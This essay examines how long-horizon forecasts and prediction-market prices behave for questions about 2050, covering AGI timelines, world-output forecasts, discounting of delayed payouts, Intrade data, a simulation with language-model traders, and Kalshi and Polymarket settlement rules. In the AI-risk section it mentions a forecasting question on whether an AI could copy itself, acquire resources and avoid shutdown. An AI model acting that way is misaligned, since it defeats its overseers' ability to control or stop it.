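Earlier in 2026, Anthropic described an attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related result. The hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, behave as Riemann predicted. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. This gave forecasters who followed the work a reason to expect an earlier date, though an approach that improves a bound may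 be unable to go further.

One surprise isn't enough to show that the forecasters were careless, and 21 people is a small group. The case does show that an answer can become known before AGI arrives, since most of the forecasters in the table above still placed AGI in the future. But mathematics is unusually well suited to early answers. The truth of the hypothesis didn't depend on future events, nobody had to build anything, and software could check the result within a day. A Mars colony needs rockets, factories and time for people to live there, so the early proof is weak evidence that a colony will also come early.

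### Do forecasts of AGI fit forecasts of world output?

If forecasters expect AGI soon and think it will transform the economy, their forecasts for output should reflect both beliefs. In February 2021, Scott Alexander compared forecasts of AGI and economic output in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*. The Metaculus forecast for the first AGI was then 2036, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2029 to 2059. To count as AGI, a system had to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics SAT, do well on a set of language problems and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI".

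Alexander compared this forecast with one for world output. The world produced about $80 trillion a year at the time and doubled its output about every 20 years, which would give perhaps $200 trillion by 2050. The Metaculus forecast was far higher, so the forecasters seemed to expect an unprecedented boom. Alexander was sceptical because many unprecedented things had happened in economic history without causing so sharp a break. From the distribution, he thought most forecasters expected between $100 trillion and $200 trillion, and a minority with enormous numbers pulled the overall figure up.

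In mid-2026 the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was September 2027, about nine years earlier than the 2021 median. For output, Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) is a close comparison. In January 2025 its 52 forecasters had a median of $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, with the middle half of the probability between $191 trillion and $1,115 trillion. Alexander's 20-year doubling would give about $197 trillion in 2047, so nearly three quarters of the probability was on faster growth than that. Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion* has a more recent conventional projection, in which output grows 2.5% a year, from $120 trillion in 2025 to about $220 trillion in 2050.

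By a rough calculation, the $348 trillion seems compatible with AGI around 2030. In mid-2026 Metaculus forecasters expected world output to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If output starts at $80 trillion in 2021, keeps its old doubling time until 2035, and then grows by 7.4% a year, it reaches about $306 trillion in 2047.

Other pairs of forecasts fit less well. The upper quartile for 2047 implies at least a one-in-four chance that output will exceed $1 quadrillion, or $1,000 trillion, in that year. But in December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Gross World Product exceed 1 quadrillion USD?* gave only a one-in-four chance that this would happen before September 2056. The two groups, forecasting on the same site about a month apart, disagreed by nine years. On the quadrillion question, the median date was 2076, with a one-in-four chance that output would not pass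 that level until after March 2100.

In August 2025, the 27 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2100* (2021) had a median forecast of $396 quadrillion, almost 5,000 times the output of 2021. Combined with the previous forecast, this gives about a 50% chance of more than $396 quadrillion in 2100, a 25% chance of less than $1 quadrillion, and a 25% chance of something in between. Someone who expects either an economic explosion or a fairly ordinary century could consistently hold those beliefs. They would think output near the median unlikely, and a small change in the chance they give to an explosion could move the median by a factor of a hundred.

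Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. In March 2025 forecasters put that year and the arrival of AGI about four years apart, although the middle half of their distribution allowed either to come first. A jump of 25% is hard to reconcile with the forecast of only 7.4% growth five years after AGI. The groups of forecasters were small, answered at different times and may have had different kinds of AGI in mind, and the site does not require their answers to agree. It is safer to use one of these forecasts as a rough indication than to combine several as if one person had made them all.

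### How soon would AGI change the world?

Whether AGI would let people know the answers to questions about 2050 early depends largely on how quickly they put it to use. Some forecasters expect this to happen fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. The main mechanism is feedback. AI that does AI research produces better AI, which does the research faster. If the same happens in other sciences and in industry, machines can design and build more machines. Karger and colleagues describe theoretical models in which output then grows at an ever-increasing rate. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. With growth like that, informed people might know the answers to many questions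 about 2050 by the late 2030s.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades. In their historical example, electricity, factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. Large gains came only after they had redesigned factories and retrained workers, about 40 years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations need evidence of safety before relying on it. If they are right, AGI in 2030 could leave much of the world's economic future in doubt well into the 2040s.

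Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues were closer to this second view. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, against 2.5% overall. The difference would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, which is a large gain but not a break with history. They also expected gradual adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI would already surpass people at most tasks in 2030, but they expected people to use generative AI for 24% of work hours that year and 62% in 2050.

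The survey is good evidence of what economists believe, but it is weaker evidence of what AGI would do, because they had no example of such a technology to learn from and most of their historical comparisons involve machines that still needed people to run them. Unlike those machines, an AGI could help redesign factories and train staff. But the electrical engineers of 1900 also understood their technology very well, and they still couldn't rebuild every factory at once. People would still have to approve medicines, pour concrete and decide whom to trust, unless they handed those jobs to AGI too.

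The dispute matters more for some questions than for others. A deadline question often needs only one success to resolve yes. One company using AGI well could found a Mars colony or develop a cure while most businesses were still working out how to use it. World output in 2050 depends on millions of businesses, so slow adoption would hold it back even if the technology were excellent. The Riemann proof needed no adoption, so it is little evidence for either side.

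*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much disputes about AI risk can depend on the time horizon. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The medians were closer partly because the second question covered more kinds of harm, but also because the groups disagreed about timing. The sceptics thought that AI might eventually do great harm but expected powerful systems, and their effects, to take longer.

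The same study looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' forecasts closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups thought that most of what would change their minds would come later, so a dramatic event in the 2020s may be informative about AI but settle little about the outcome in 2100.

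### When AGI makes 2050 harder to predict

The arrival of AGI can make the answer to a state-at-a-date question less certain. Before then, a forecaster can extrapolate from long experience. World output has usually grown by a few per cent a year, and growth of 2% to 3% a year from 2035 to 2050 would multiply it by between 1.3 and 1.6. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for growth five years after AGI runs from 3.4% to 11.6%. If growth continued for 15 years, output would multiply by 1.6 at the lower rate and by 5.2 at the higher. Someone who learned in 2030 that AGI had arrived would therefore have equally good reason to raise her forecast for 2050 and to widen its range.

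This doesn't contradict the rule that a consistent forecaster expects to become more certain on average. Before AGI arrives, her forecast covers both the world with early AGI and the world without it. News of early AGI rules out the world without it, which is easier to predict, so she becomes less certain. News that AGI was still far away would have made her more certain.

Karger and colleagues found this widening in forecasts of the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% in early 2026. The economists' combined forecasts gave an 80% chance that it would be between about 57% and 65% in 2030. In the rapid scenario, that range was 53% to 64% for 2030 and 45% to 65% for 2050. A rate of 65% would be slightly higher than today's, while 45% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

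Fast change also makes the last years before a resolution date more important. In an ordinary economy, a good measurement of output in 2045 is a strong guide to output in 2050. It is a much weaker guide if output can double in five years, or if a war or a new policy can undo a decade of growth just as quickly. The reveal date for a state-at-a-date question could then fall close to 2050 even if AGI had arrived 20 years earlier. Deadline questions are less affected, because later events can't reverse a Yes.

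AGI would widen some forecasts more than others. On Metaculus in mid-2026, the middle half of the forecast for the world's biological human population five years after AGI ran from 8.4 billion to 9.3 billion. Most of the people who will be alive in five years are alive already, and forecasters gave human extinction within that time a 1% chance. For the share of the US population in work, the middle half ran from 18% to 56%. Only 28 people had answered the employment question and 41 the population question, but the contrast is what one would expect, because AGI could change employment much faster than population size.

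## The price of a contract whose answer comes before its payout

If AGI or something else reveals the answer to a question about 2050 early, people who forecast it correctly may still have to wait until the stated date for their money. The wait lowers what a contract is worth today and can keep its price far from the probability traders assign to the outcome.

A hypothetical contract shows how large the effect can be. It pays $1 at the start of 2050, about 23 years from now, if the answer is Yes, and nothing if it is No. A trader puts the chance of Yes at 30% and expects everyone to know the answer in five years. She can earn a safe 4% a year elsewhere and cares only about her expected wealth.

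### What a dollar in 2050 is worth today

At 4% interest, $1 grows to 1.04^T dollars in T years. A dollar that arrives in T years is therefore worth 1/1.04^T today, a figure called the discount factor. For 23 years it is 0.406, so the trader values a Yes contract at

0.30 × 0.406 = 0.122

or about 12 cents. If the exchange paid as soon as people knew the answer, she would wait only five years. The discount factor would be 0.822 and the contract would be worth about 25 cents. Early settlement would double its value without any change in her forecast, although an exchange's rules may allow it for only one of the two answers.

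Selling the contract once the answer is known doesn't make it worth more to her today, because the buyer will pay less to make up for the remaining wait. Suppose that in five years the answer turns out to be Yes. The buyer then has to wait 18 years for the dollar, which at 4% is worth 49 cents, so the contract should trade near 49 cents even though everyone knows it will win. A 30% chance of 49 cents in five years is worth 12 cents today, the same as if she held it until the payout.

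Some exchanges let traders cancel a Yes against a No and release the dollar behind the pair, which gives winners another way to get their money early. Someone with a losing No would accept a few cents for it, so a winner who bought it and canceled the pair could get more than 49 cents. How much more would depend on bargaining, since the losers would know that the winners' alternative was to wait. The figures here exclude such deals.

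The calculation changes if the exchange pays interest on positions, say 4% a year on the market value of each contract. Once people know that the answer is Yes, the contract pays 4 cents a year and then a dollar, just as a dollar in a savings account would, so it should trade at $1, not 49 cents. If the price stays at 30 cents until the answer is known, the trader collects 1.2 cents a year for five years, which is worth 5.3 cents today. Her 30% chance of then holding a contract worth $1 adds 24.7 cents, for a total of 30 cents, which matches her probability.

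### The prices at which she does nothing

The trader could also buy No, which she gives a 70% chance. With late payment and no interest, a No is worth 0.70 × 0.406, or about 28 cents, to her. A No costs $1 minus the price of a Yes, so she would buy one only if a Yes cost at least 72 cents. She would buy a Yes only at 12 cents or less, so at any price in between she is better off keeping her money in her savings account.

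| Terms | Value of Yes today | Value of No today | Yes prices at which she stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2050, no interest | 12 cents | 28 cents | 12–72 cents |
| Either answer paid in five years, no interest | 25 cents | 58 cents | 25–42 cents |
| Paid in 2050, 3.5% interest on positions | 27 cents | 63 cents | 27–37 cents |
| Paid in 2050, 4% interest on positions | 30 cents | 70 cents | None |

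In the third row, she loses half a percentage point a year compared with her savings account. Each year of waiting multiplies the contract's value by 1.035/1.04, or by 0.895 over 23 years.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. Let p be the price, q the trader's probability, and b the amount to which $1 would grow elsewhere by the payout date. With no interest on positions, the trader stays out whenever

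1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

Here b is 2.46, and a q of 30% gives the range of 12 to 72 cents. If the contract were priced at 20 or 60 cents, an observer could not tell from her decision not to trade whether she agreed with the price.

When the payout is 23 years away, even extreme disagreement is not enough to produce a trade. To create a contract, an exchange must collect a total of one dollar from a Yes buyer and a No buyer. If each is certain of being right and discounts at 4% a year, each would pay at most 41 cents. Together they offer 81 cents after rounding, 19 cents too little. At that rate, their offers total less than a dollar whenever the payout is more than about 18 years away. They offer less because they don't receive interest on the dollar, which the exchange holds and could grow to $2.46 by 2050.

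This calculation assumes that both people plan to hold their contracts until payout or sell them at a fair price. People who enjoy betting, or who expect to sell to someone more optimistic, may still trade.

### Early news without early payment

In the first row of the table, the contract is worth 12 cents today whether people learn the answer in five years, in ten, or only in 2050. The timing affects only the path its price follows. If the answer is known in five years, the price should rise gradually from 12 to 15 cents as the payout approaches, and then move to either 49 cents or zero. If nobody knows until the end, it should rise gradually to 30 cents by 2050 and then move to $1 or zero.

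The financial economist Stephen Ross proved a general version of this result in 1989. Lombardi (2017) explains in *Financial Reporting and the Market Risk Premium* that Ross assumed prices leave no opportunities for riskless profit. From this assumption, Ross showed that an asset's volatility must match the rate at which information about it arrives, but that the timing of the information does not affect the asset's price today.

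The result needs two further conditions. The information must not change what the asset pays or when, and it must not change how investors value risky payments across the economy. An exchange that settles early breaks the first condition, which is why the contract then rises to 25 cents. The second condition seems reasonable for most questions about 2050, since news about a Mars colony, for example, would hardly affect interest rates. But news about AGI might well affect both interest rates and the value of money.

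Economists have questioned the second condition for large, economy-wide risks. In *Resolution of Uncertainty and Asset Prices*, Eden and Loewenstein (1999) extended Ross's model and found that asset prices in general rise if investors expect early news to resolve part of the uncertainty about an economy-wide shock. Lombardi's own data support the same view. From the 1920s to 2015, US shares earned about 5.3% a year more than safe assets during the four periods when most companies report their earnings, and 2.4% more during the rest of the year. Each part covers about half the days.

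The closest test of the invented contract comes from Schlag, Thimme and Weber (2020), in *Implied Volatility Duration*. They begin with two claims that each pay $1 on the same date with the same probability. Investors learn the outcome of one early and the outcome of the other only at the end. To find similar real assets, they used option prices from 1996 to 2015, which indicate how much investors expect a share to move over different periods. They paired shares with almost the same expected volatility over a year but very different expected volatility over the next 30 days. The shares whose uncertainty would last longer returned an average of 5.2 percentage points a year more. In a broader set of pairs with smaller differences, the gap was 1.3 points. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* also finds signs that investors prefer to learn outcomes early, using S&P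 500 options before US Federal Reserve interest-rate announcements.

Suppose the trader wanted one extra percentage point of return for each year in which she didn't know the answer. With late payment and no interest, a Yes would be worth 11.6 cents if she expected to know the answer in five years and 9.8 cents if she didn't expect to know until 2050. This 1.8-cent difference is much smaller than the effect of the payment date. It may still be too large for a contract like this, because investors have less reason to demand extra return on a small bet than on shares that make up much of their wealth.

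### Why waiting can push prices towards 50%

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, argues that a long wait for the payout biases prices because one side usually has to put up more money than the other. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer puts up 20 cents and a No buyer 80. If each thinks the price is off by two cents in their favor, the Yes buyer expects a 10% return and the No buyer only 2.5%. A safe investment at 4% a year would earn about 8% over two years, so the Yes buyer has a reason to trade and the No buyer doesn't. With fewer people buying No, the price of Yes rises. Above 50 cents, Yes buyers put up more money, so the bias lowers the price of Yes instead.

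The difference in capital required from the two sides is largest for very unlikely events. The 2024 blog post *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* points out, in discussing bets on UFOs, that a No holder needs about 50 times as much capital as a Yes holder when the price is 2 cents. Someone who thinks the event is nearly impossible has to lock up 98 cents for years to win 2 cents.

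Page and Clemen reach a similar conclusion by considering the range of probabilities at which traders stay out. If money would grow by 10% elsewhere before the payout and a contract costs 20 cents, anyone who thinks the probability is between 12% and 22% won't trade. Most of that range lies below the price, so the wait mainly deters people who would otherwise have bought No.

This doesn't guarantee a bias. At a low price, each No buyer can afford fewer contracts than a Yes buyer with the same budget, so losing a No buyer removes less demand. If beliefs were spread evenly around the price, this would exactly offset the larger number of No buyers who leave. Page and Clemen show that a low price rises towards 50% if more traders have beliefs just below it than just above it, and a high price falls towards 50% if the reverse is true. This is likely when most traders roughly agree and a minority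 see a much greater chance of an upset.

A price of 20 cents for an event in 2050 may therefore be too high, even if every trader is careful and well informed. The argument has little bearing on a price near 50 cents, where both sides put up about the same amount.

### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the theory on Intrade, an exchange that once hosted many political and sports contracts. Their data cover 1,787 markets and more than 500,000 trades between 2002 and 2007. They compared prices with how often the events happened, allowing for dependence between markets on the same election or competition.

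Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. These prices were too close to 50%, by 4.7 and 7.4 percentage points respectively. In political markets, the errors were 9.1 points at 20 cents and 12.8 at 80 cents.

The errors were also larger when more than 100 days remained before expiry. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) puts the bias for contracts this far from expiry at 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents. Page and Clemen chart the difference but don't give these figures in their text, so the range is best treated as approximate.

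The link between time and error supports the discounting theory but doesn't prove it, because people also know less about distant events, which could make their beliefs less accurate. Page and Clemen note that discounting alone can explain the pattern, but their data cannot separate the two causes.

Another result fits the theory poorly. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody trading for profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that expires in a year. Page and Clemen found that some people did, and that prices very close to zero and $1 were fairly accurate. They suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted the price to influence others.

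They also tested whether a trader could have profited from the bias. In the second half of their data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below earned 9.55% on average. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing. More patient traders could have profited, but they may have been too few, or had too little money, to correct the prices.

Interest payments didn't remove the bias either. Intrade paid interest, but only on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that successful traders could earn more by trading than a bank would pay in interest. Someone who earns 2% on each trade can make more than 10% by using the same money for five trades in a row, but not while it is tied up in a long contract.

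None of these markets lasted more than 649 days. The curve that Page and Clemen fitted flattens as the time to expiry grows, and for contracts a few years from expiry it would put every price near 50 cents, whatever the event's probability. Maresca found that for events with a 5% or 95% chance, the curve gives an implausible bias of more than 30 points at two years. We can't use the Intrade data to correct the prices of contracts that expire in 2050.

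### A simulation with AI traders

Maresca wanted to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having less information, and to find out whether paying interest on positions helps. No long real market had yet run its full course with interest, because Kalshi began paying it in October 2024 and Polymarket, another large exchange, in September 2025. Maresca instead ran 400 simulated markets in which the traders were copies of GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI.

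Each market had ten AI traders with $10,000 apiece. Five were told to accept high risk and five to accept medium risk. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. One trader that saw 12 successes estimated the probability at 6.4% and began by offering 90 cents for No contracts.

The traders could place orders in ten rounds. Then they divided their remaining cash between a safe investment earning 4% a year and a risky one with an expected return of 10% a year. In 200 markets the event resolved after four days, and in another 200 after two years. In each set, 100 markets also paid interest at the safe rate on the final market value of each trader's contracts.

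| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Total trading per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the two-year wait increased the average price error by 0.72 percentage points. Interest removed about 83% of this increase and raised the share of wealth in contracts from 17% to 62%. Maresca suggests that the higher participation may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because other research finds that thin markets are easier to manipulate. Interest did little to narrow the final gap between buying and selling prices.

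Maresca extended Antweiler's model to fit the experiment, and the extended model implied a bias of about 6 points, roughly eight times the observed effect. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, but several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion.

The 0.72 points are the increase in the average size of the error, regardless of direction. The push towards 50% could have been somewhat larger than that, because it could have cancelled some errors in the opposite direction, but a push of 6 points would have increased the average error far more. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers as the price, instead of the last trade, the estimated effect fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant.

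A bigger concern is that all ten rounds took place before the two years began, so a trader could buy a contract in one round, sell it in another and still put the cash into the outside investments. In a real market, traders miss out on interest on their money while they wait for the price to move. The simulation therefore tested how traders behave when they face a long wait for the payout, but not how they behave when they must wait to trade on news.

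Some of the prices are also hard to explain as the choices of careful investors. With no interest on positions, a contract bought at 95 cents could gain at most about 5% in two years, while the safe investment guaranteed 8%. Nobody trying to maximise wealth should have planned to hold a contract until payout if it cost more than about 93 cents. Yet the average error over the ten rounds was only 2.1 points, so traders often dealt at more extreme prices. They may have planned to resell, or given too little thought to the alternatives. Maresca argues that language models are, if anything, more rational than people in such experiments, which should strengthen the effect of waiting, but these prices give some reason to doubt that they are.

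Unlike the AI traders, people may also need their money for a house, lose interest in a question, or doubt that an exchange will still exist in 2050. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk after they mostly avoided the market in trial runs, but such people may hold much of the money that could correct a price in a real market.

Two years is also a much shorter wait than 23. At Maresca's rates, $100 grows over two years to $108 in the safe investment and is expected to grow to $121 in the risky one. Over 23 years, it grows to about $246 in the safe investment and an expected $895 in the risky one. Interest at the safe rate therefore leaves only a modest gap after two years but a very large one after 23. The experiment is good evidence that interest attracts traders to contracts lasting a couple of years, but it provides little basis for estimating the bias in a contract for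 2050.

### Interest and loans on current platforms

In December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions. It values positions at their last traded prices each midnight, New York time, and pays interest monthly. To earn interest, customers must be in the United States or its territories and keep an average balance of at least $250.

Polymarket offered a 4.00% "Holding Reward" in March 2026, only in certain markets. It pays the reward from its own treasury and may limit the total. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that also gives customers access to prediction markets, advertised 3.13% on forecast contracts in July 2026.

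These interest payments matter a lot to someone betting against an unlikely event. In June 2026, a trader could buy No on Kalshi's Mars colony contract for about 82 cents. Without interest, a trader certain there would be no colony could expect to earn less than 0.9% a year by holding it until 2050. Interest at 3.5% raises this to about 4.4%, which is competitive with a savings account. The payments therefore remove much of the reason to expect the Mars price to be too high, at least for traders whose alternative is a safe investment.

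Interest on a position is less likely to satisfy traders who would otherwise own shares. Suppose the trader in the invented example could earn 7% a year elsewhere and received 3.5% on her position. A Yes would be worth about 14 cents to her, and she would stay out at any price from 14 to 67 cents. That range is nearly as wide as it would be for someone with a 4% alternative and no interest. To address this, Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio suited to each person's attitude to risk. A trader could then keep the return on shares while holding a contract.

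Another drawback of paying interest on a position's market value is that the interest falls with the price. In an example from Maresca, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25, so she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she spent. Someone who buys an underpriced contract also earns interest on the low price for as long as the price stays low.

These rates also aren't guaranteed to last until 2050. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* introduced interest on positions in October 2024 at a rate of 4.05%. The rate has since fallen by more than half a point, and both Kalshi and Polymarket reserve the right to change their rates. A fall matters little if interest rates fall everywhere. But if an exchange stopped paying interest altogether, a contract already known to win, with 18 years left until payout, could drop from about $1 to 49 cents.

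Manifold, which uses play money, for a long time gave traders loans instead. A loan returns part of the money tied up in a position, and the trader repays it later. An interest-free loan of the whole stake would have the same effect as full interest. If the trader in the example bought Yes at 30 cents, received 30 cents back at once and repaid it in 2050, she would have no money tied up until then. Her expected payout in 2050 would equal her debt, so 30 cents would be a fair price. A real-money exchange would find this risky, because traders who had lost their bets would still owe the loan.

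### Do markets misprice slow democratic decline?

Critics have used these arguments to dismiss particular forecasts. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that readers should trust experts over markets on whether American democracy is deteriorating. It tracks nine forecasts from October 2025 to March 2026, on questions such as whether Donald Trump would attempt a third term or whether the United States would have a civil war. The median change was three percentage points. Meanwhile, according to the post, political scientists surveyed by the research group Bright Line Watch had lowered their rating of American democracy by 14 points on a 100-point scale.

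The post explains the difference mainly by the cost of waiting. Traders who see that a long contract is too cheap may still prefer a savings account, so nobody corrects the price. The invented contract shows that this can happen, but the nine forecasts are poor evidence for it. Only one came from a real-money market. Five were on Manifold, which uses play money, and three were on Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet. A reply to the post makes this objection and adds that Manifold had a loan system to reduce the cost of tying up play money.

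Another objection in the same reply is that changes in probability aren't comparable to changes in a rating. A country's score for the quality of its democracy could fall by 14 points without a civil war becoming any more likely. The dates also don't match, since the experts' rating fell from 67 to 53 between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the forecast comparison began. If forecasters had already taken the same events into account, they had no reason to lower their probabilities again that winter.

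Delayed payment tends to make prices too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The one real-money forecast, on whether Trump would win the 2028 presidential election, stood at 2% in March 2026. Without interest, buying No at 98 cents would have earned about 2% by the election, while a savings account at 4% would have earned about 11%. Few people had a financial reason to push the price down, so it may have overstated Trump's chances. Delayed payment would make a forecast of democratic decline too low only if the decline were more likely than not.

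Some forecasts also moved a good deal. On Manifold, the chance that the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term fell from 69% to 40%. The post gives a starting figure of 23% for a Manifold market on the end of democracy, which implies a fall of about three points. According to the reply, that market was in the 40s in October 2025, which would mean a fall of about 20 points.

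The post's stronger point is about wording. Metaculus counts a conflict as a civil war only if at least 500 people die in combat within six months, after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act, a law that allows the use of troops inside the country. Democracy could weaken badly without such a conflict. On one Manifold market, a proposed change to the criteria lowered the forecast by 18 points. Even if every contract paid full interest, someone worried about gradual decline may therefore learn more from expert ratings, which measure it directly, than from the probability of a coup or a war.

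## Platform rules for settling and scoring a question early

Early payment would raise the value of the hypothetical Yes contract from 12 cents to 25, but only if the exchange's rules allow it. Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus can all settle some questions before their stated dates, but they differ in which answers they can settle early and who decides that an answer is clear. Early settlement can also change a forecaster's score, and under some scoring rules it gives her a reason to report a probability she doesn't believe.

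### Kalshi's early-closing clause

Kalshi's *HLS* sets out the terms of a contract on whether SpaceX's Starship lunar lander will have a test launch before a given date. If an event meets the contract's "Payout Criterion", "expiration will be moved to an earlier date and time". Kalshi then pays by the day after expiration, unless it opens a review.

The Payout Criterion is the set of outcomes for which Yes holders get a dollar. Here it contains only a test launch before the date, so a No can never trigger the clause. If SpaceX scrapped the lander years earlier, everyone would know the answer was No, but No holders would still have to wait to be paid.

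For the trader in the invented example, the clause doubles the value of a Yes but leaves the value of a No at 28 cents. Only Yes buyers can now afford to pay more, so a contract with this clause should trade at a somewhat higher price than one without it, even if each trader's beliefs are the same in both cases.

Whether the clause applies therefore depends on how the question is worded. A question about whether US unemployment will stay above 5% can only be answered early with a No, so the clause would not apply. If the question instead asked whether unemployment would fall to 5% or lower, a report of such a fall would make the answer Yes and could lead to payment within days.

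An exchange can also write a clause that settles a contract early as No. Kalshi's *STARSHIPMARS* covers a contract on whether SpaceX will launch a crewed Starship mission to Mars by a given date. The contract expires early if the launch happens or if SpaceX announces that it will miss the deadline. This works because one company controls the attempt. No organisation controls every possible attempt to establish a Mars colony before 2050, so none could make a similar announcement about that question. SpaceX might also change its plans after announcing that it would miss the deadline and launch in time, but Kalshi would already have paid the No side and would not reopen the contract.

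The promise to close early is a little weaker than it sounds, because the lunar lander terms refer to a general rule, and under the January 2025 rulebook Kalshi "may" bring the expiration forward but doesn't have to. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) added that power two months earlier. The clearing house, which holds traders' money, keeps whatever it earns on that money beyond the interest it pays them, so it has no financial reason to hurry. But traders want their money quickly, and Kalshi wants to keep them as customers.

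### Obvious answers that don't yet count

In October 2025, Kalshi amended election contracts that required an official certification or a swearing-in before they could settle, even though their answers were obvious within hours or days. Under the amendment, Kalshi can settle them once at least four of eight named news organisations have declared a winner, none of the eight has contradicted them, and 48 hours have passed without a retraction.

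This change replaces one formal test with an earlier one, and the two can give different results. Suppose a newly elected attorney general dies before taking the oath and the governor appoints someone from the other party. Under the original terms, the market would pay out based on the party of the person sworn in, but under the amended terms it could already have paid out based on the party that won the vote. Kalshi expected such cases to have little or no effect. It also said it expected to compensate traders who had bought positions on the 2025 elections before the notice and lost money because of the change.

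Kalshi made the amendment under its emergency powers and applied it to 20 types of contract it had already certified. Someone who buys a contract for 2050 should therefore expect some of the rules to change before it settles. Kalshi can also name a new source if the original disappears, as some probably will over 24 years. If it can't determine the answer at expiration, it may pay both sides according to the last traded price.

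Kalshi has settled at the last price even when the news looked decisive. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a contract on Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, with about $21.7 million in trading. When Khamenei died, Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before his death, citing an exception in the contract's rules. In March 2026 it filed an amendment to add a similar exception to its general rulebook, covering any contract whose main subject is a person who dies before expiration. For example, a contract on whether a named astronaut will reach Mars before 2050 would have an obvious answer if she died in 2035. Under the exception, a Yes holder could still collect 20 cents if that was the last price before her death.

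Polymarket leaves more of the decision to outsiders. Its rules name a source and the date on which a market becomes eligible for resolution. According to Polymarket, anyone can then propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Proposers get the bond back with a reward if they are right and no one disputes the answer, and lose it if they are wrong or too early. If someone disputes the first proposal, UMA, the service that handles these proposals, opens a second request, which decides the market. One possible result is "too early".

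The voters who decide disputes sometimes accept an answer before the formal conditions are met. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a tendency to settle early when a market trades near 99.8% and credible reports agree, even without formal confirmation. Unlike Kalshi's usual clause, this practice can help either side.

A price test works poorly for distant questions. At 4% interest, and with no interest on positions, a share that is sure to win is worth 99.8 cents only in the last three weeks before payment. With 18 years left, it is worth 49 cents. The same facts could also produce a low or a high price, depending on when traders expect settlement. If they expect voters to wait for the stated date, the price stays low and voters see no sign of agreement, but if they expect early settlement, the price rises close to a dollar and voters have the evidence they wanted. Polymarket's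 4% holding reward would solve much of this problem, but only in the markets that receive it.

Polymarket can add "Additional context" to a market's rules after trading has begun, to cover unforeseen circumstances. This helps when a question turns out to be ambiguous, but even a trader who read the original wording carefully has to guess what will be added.

Questions on Manifold and Metaculus can also have a clear answer before they can resolve. The Manifold market on who would solve the Riemann hypothesis still requires publication in a journal, although software has checked the proof. Such delays are hard to avoid because a strict test protects traders from a hasty or biased judge. At best, a question writer can choose a test that informed people would expect to be met soon after the answer becomes clear.

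### Fixed dates, early closing and trigger events

Question writers have several ways to set the time of settlement.

| Design | When a correct Yes pays | When a correct No pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | On the date | On the date | Everyone waits, even if the answer is known |
| Deadline that closes early on a Yes | Soon after the event | At the deadline | Favours Yes holders |
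| Deadline that closes early on either answer | Soon after the event | Once a named source rules the event out | Few events have such a source |
| Trigger event with a final date | A set time after the trigger | At the same time as a Yes | The trigger may be late, disputed or never come |

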